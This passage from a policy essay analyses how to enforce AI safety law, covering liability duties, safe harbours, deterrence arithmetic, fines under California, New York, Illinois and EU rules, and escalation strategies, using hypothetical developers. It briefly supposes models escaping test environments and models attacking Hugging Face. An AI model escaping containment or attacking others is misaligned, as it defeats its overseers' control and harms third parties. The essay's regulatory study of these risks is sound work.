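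Some senators want to create a general duty specifically for AI. Under the AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, a developer would be liable for harm if it failed to take reasonable care in designing an AI system or warning about its dangers. The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could sue. The bill treats AI systems as products, so a court might have to decide whether a model still in testing counts as a product. Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. That duty might not protect Hugging Face, because it was not a user of the models that attacked it.

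Under either duty, the courts would have to define "reasonable" or "foreseeable". Congress could reduce that uncertainty with a safe harbour, a stated way of complying that protects a developer from some or all liability. A developer that wanted certainty would then know what to do, and the general duty would still cover dangers that the drafters of the safe harbour had missed.

A safe harbour could change how much the developer in the earlier example spends on safeguards. Under the vague duty, it spent nothing when the authorities pursued one breach in four. If spending 20 guaranteed that it would not be liable, its total cost would be 20, compared with an expected 22.5 if it spent nothing, so it would spend 20. But when the authorities pursued every breach, the developer spent 30 under the vague duty alone, and the safe harbour would reduce that to 20. A safe harbour therefore helps most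 where enforcement is weak, but unless the drafter sets the required level high enough, it can do harm where enforcement is strong.

Ohio tried a version of this for data breaches in 2018. A company there can defend itself against certain claims by showing that its cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. Ohio could use frameworks that companies already followed, but drafters in AI have few accepted measures to choose from. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by private bodies a defence against some injury claims. That approach depends heavily on how strict the certifiers are, because a lenient certifier could protect a careless developer from claims by people it had hurt.

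A narrower safe harbour for Arden could create a presumption instead of complete immunity:

When one of Arden's models escapes during testing, a court presumes that Arden took reasonable care if Arden can prove that an outside team spent ten working days in the previous six months trying to break out of the test environment, that Arden fixed every weakness the team found, and that it reported every earlier escape it knew of to the state within 72 hours. The presumption does not apply if Arden knew of a danger that these measures would not address, and it expires after two years.

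Arden could check the list's requirements for the ten days, the repairs and the reports before it began a test. Completing the list would not excuse Arden for ignoring an obvious danger, because a plaintiff could still rebut the presumption with evidence of what Arden knew. Legislators would have to review the measures every two years so that the industry did not come to treat an outdated list as all the care it owed.

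The reporting condition would also reduce the risk to Arden of admitting an escape. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can similarly avoid a penalty in most cases, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Legislators could likewise deny Arden the presumption when an escape injured someone, but Arden would then lose its protection in the cases where it had the most to fear from a lawsuit.

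## Setting penalties that change a developer's decision

Losing a legal defence matters to Arden only if somebody is likely to sue, and only as much as the lawsuit could cost. The economist Gary Becker built a general theory of law enforcement on this kind of calculation in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. A penalty therefore deters a company that thinks this way only if

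p · F > G

where p is the chance that the company will have to pay, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach. If Arden gains $4 million from a breach and has a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine must exceed $16 million. A fine that merely takes back the $4 million would deter Arden only if it were certain to pay.

The chance p covers every step of enforcement, from noticing a breach to pursuing it, and vague wording usually lowers p. In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling p, and Becker pointed out that raising a fine costs the state far less than hiring investigators. But he also mentioned that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. This may also be true of AI companies, since the executive who orders an early release may have left by the time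 the company is fined.

### What the laws allow

The maximum fines below come from the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Illinois text is the version the state Senate sent to the House, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no later amendment.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who seeks or imposes it | Since when |
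|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, through a court | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, through a court | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, through a court | From 1 January 2027 |
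| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

Earlier versions of the American laws set higher maximum penalties. Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Morrison Foerster reports that New York's amendment reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said "one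 could argue that $3 million is not enough".

The fines in all three states apply only to large developers. California's smaller frontier developers also have duties, such as reporting critical incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for neglecting them, so the attorney general would have to use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. Victims cannot sue for these fines either, so in each state p depends on a single office. Illinois pays the fines into a fund linked to its attorney general, which may give that office an extra reason to bring cases.

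The EU's €15 million figure sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of their turnover would be less than that. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing therefore risks a fine of at most €15 million.

The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that reasonably misread a vague requirement has a defence. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds requested documents or supplies misleading ones, so a developer can't limit its possible fine by hiding evidence.

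### Releasing two weeks early

Suppose Corran, Arden's rival, has an annual turnover of $20 billion. Its framework requires a monitoring system that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and the system needs two more weeks of work. Corran would gain $20 million by releasing its new model now.

A single $1 million fine cannot deter Corran, because even if Corran were certain to pay it, the company would still be $19 million ahead. With the $10 million maximum that California's legislators removed, Corran would still have been $10 million ahead. SB 1047's formula would have been a stronger deterrent. If the computing power for Corran's model cost $500 million, a first violation could have cost Corran $50 million, and the company would have waited if it saw more than a 40 percent chance of having to pay that much.

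The EU could fine Corran up to $600 million. Corran's $20 million gain is 3.3 percent of that, so the maximum fine deters Corran once the chance of paying it exceeds about one in thirty. Even if only one breach in eight had any consequence, as in the earlier illustration, the expected fine would be $75 million and Corran would wait.

This calculation assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which it might not do for a two-week breach that hurt nobody. If Corran expects a fine of $60 million, the chance of paying it has to exceed one in three to deter the company. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules by early December, so Corran's lawyers have no earlier case to go by.

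A maximum fine of $1 million can still enforce requirements that are cheap to meet. If a safety report costs Corran $200,000 to prepare and the attorney general would impose the full fine for nine out of ten missing reports, not publishing it would cost Corran $900,000 on average, well above the cost of preparing it.

Illinois may have set its fine for a first missed audit too low. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state, unlike California and New York, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million or more, which is as much as the maximum fine for a first missed audit. A developer that cared only about money could therefore skip its first audit without losing any. The $3 million fine for later failures gives it a stronger reason to comply.

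### What counts as one violation

If Corran released its model fourteen days early, a court could count this as one violation or as fourteen. The penalty sections of the three state laws do not specify how to count violations. The count can affect the total penalty more than the amount per violation does, as the table shows, assuming all three laws are in force and Corran pays the maximum under each.

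| How courts count | California | New York | Illinois | Total | Chance of paying needed to deter Corran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One early release | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | Impossible |
| Fourteen days | $14 million | $40 million | $40 million | $94 million | 21 percent |
| 1,000 business customers | $1 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.0 billion | 0.3 percent |

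A court might count customers, since California courts have counted violations generously under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on advertising. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. However, this way of counting suits false statements better than a missing safeguard, and SB 53 requires courts to set the amount according to how severe the violation is.

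The laws in New York and Illinois also don't specify whether a court must have ruled on an earlier violation before the higher fines for later violations apply. Suppose Corran releases four models early, before any case ends, and gains $80 million. It would owe each state $4 million if all four counted as first violations, or $10 million if the last three counted as later ones, and neither amount would deter it. A drafter could avoid both disputes by making each day without a required safeguard a separate violation and setting the daily fine above what a developer could earn in a day.

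### Consequences other than fines

Governments and campaigners have imposed other consequences on AI developers, but apparently never after a court or regulator found that a developer had broken a safety standard.

An order to change conduct can be more useful than a fine because it addresses the danger directly. California asked a court for such orders against OpenAI but had not obtained one by early December. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. That order concerned privacy, but it shows that a regulator can act quickly when it doesn't need to win a lawsuit first.

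New York's attorney general may find it harder to get such an order. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), let a court impose a fine and grant an injunction, but the current section on violations mentions only the fine. She might still seek an injunction under an older New York law that covers businesses that repeatedly break the law.

Limits on market access hurt a large company most. Corran earns about $55 million a day, so if a quarter of its sales are in the EU, each day off that market costs it about $14 million in revenue. Two days would cost more than it gained by releasing early, at least in sales. The United States used this kind of power in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The controls did more damage than any fine under SB 53 could, but Anthropic had no published standard to consult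 beforehand, and a developer can't avoid a penalty by complying if it doesn't know what would trigger it.

Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March. The order punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models, so the threat of losing government business can push a developer to drop a safeguard as well as to adopt one. If a contract instead required Corran to follow its published framework, a violation would give the government a clear reason to cancel, and that threat would matter even if no attorney general were monitoring the company.

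An insurer can charge a careless developer more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with careless plant operators. Suppose an insurer covers Corran for $500 million and thinks the missing monitoring system raises the yearly chance of a total loss from 1 percent to 3 percent. To cover the added risk, it would have to raise the yearly premium by $10 million, half of what Corran gained. Corran would pay this before any accident, and no prosecutor would have to act. However, insurers have few past losses to estimate these chances from, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy covers. No insurer is publicly known to have raised a developer's premium for breaking a safety standard.

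Bad publicity is a penalty that requires no legal authority, and developers have already faced it over their own safety promises, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. It works best when the promise is clear, because a company can dispute vague wording much more easily than it can explain a missed date. Even a clear scandal may do a developer little harm if its customers don't mind, as xAI's contract with the Pentagon suggests.

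### Beginning with persuasion

An enforcer with several of these consequences available has to decide which to use first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend starting with persuasion and escalating only if the company doesn't cooperate. They picture the options as a pyramid with advice and discussion at the broad base, where most cases end. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, in that order. The narrow top is the suspension and finally the loss of the company's licence. If the company starts to comply, the enforcer moves back down.

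Ayres and Braithwaite reason that some companies want to obey the law, while others obey only when disobeying costs more. The willing companies would resent an immediate fine and might then share less information. An enforcer that always punishes therefore wastes money and goodwill on them, but one that always persuades lets the other companies take advantage of it. Persuasion works better when companies know the enforcer could impose a much harsher penalty. The pyramid also needs middle steps, because a company won't believe a threat to close it down over a small breach.

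The EU AI Act contains most of such a pyramid. The Commission can request information, but must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information". The Commission can then evaluate a model, with help from independent experts and access to source code if necessary (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter (European Commission, *Article 93*). The higher levels are demands for specific safeguards, fines, and the withdrawal or recall of the model.

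The dialogue could also make a vague requirement more precise. Corran might promise to have outsiders test its monitoring system for twenty days before each release. If the Commission made that promise binding, a general duty to reduce risk would become a specific rule for Corran.

SB 53 gives California's attorney general a much narrower range of responses. His office can write to a developer informally, but the only sanction in the law is a lawsuit for a civil penalty, so the pyramid has almost no intermediate steps and its most severe sanction is very mild. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state enforces them. SB 53 is similar, but in their version the regulator must first approve the rules and can reject those that are too weak.

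### Honest misreadings

Persuasion suits unclear requirements because a first breach may be an honest mistake. Suppose nine in ten developers are careful and one in ten breaks any rule that costs it money. The requirement is vague enough that a careful developer misreads it 20 percent of the time. After a first breach, there is only about a 36 percent chance that the developer broke the rule deliberately, so a heavy fine would probably hit a company that meant to comply.

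The enforcer instead writes to the developer to explain exactly what the requirement means. Careful developers then get it wrong only 2 percent of the time. If the developer breaks the requirement again, the enforcer can be about 97 percent sure it is careless, which makes a fine much easier to justify. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, California could have written to OpenAI that the extra safeguards applied to every model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI could have challenged that reading, but if it did the same thing with its next model, it could no longer have called the wording ambiguous.

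The drawback is that a careless developer can breach each unclear requirement once without penalty. Corran would keep its $20 million and receive a letter. The enforcer can reduce this problem by publishing the letters, with trade secrets removed, so that a letter to Corran also warns Arden and every other developer. Publication would also help outsiders notice if the enforcer had become too friendly with the companies. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about this risk and wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator.

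### When a single breach could be catastrophic

Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky argued in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that gradual escalation is unsuitable where there is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic damage, because the damage may occur before the regulator reaches the higher steps.

Suppose the missing monitoring system creates a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone uses Corran's model in an attack causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, five times what Corran gains by not waiting. A polite letter sent a month after the release would not reduce the risk during that month. Threatening to fine Corran after an attack wouldn't help much either, because it could not pay $100 billion. The penalty has to apply when the safeguard is missing, whether or not anyone is hurt.

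An enforcer can stop a dangerous release immediately and still be lenient about blame. A drafter might write:

> If the regulator notifies Corran in writing that a released model lacks a safeguard against biological weapons that Corran's framework requires, Corran withdraws the model within 24 hours. The notice lapses after ten working days unless the regulator publishes its reasons. Corran pays no fine for a first breach if its reading of the requirement was reasonable.

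Corran would lose sales even when it had made an honest mistake, and sometimes when the regulator was the one mistaken. The ten-day limit and the published reasons would give it more protection than Anthropic had in June. The EU's rules already allow something similar, since the Commission can request a withdrawal without holding a structured dialogue.

Withdrawing a model comes too late if Corran has published its weights, because other people will have copies. It also does nothing about a model that escapes during testing. In both cases the regulator has to act beforehand. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but somebody must first tell it that a model needs evaluating. A requirement to obtain approval, like the one that made Arden wait for its panel, makes the developer responsible for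 doing so. Corran would then break a clear rule as soon as it went ahead without an answer, and the regulator could skip the warning letter because Corran could not have misread the rule.
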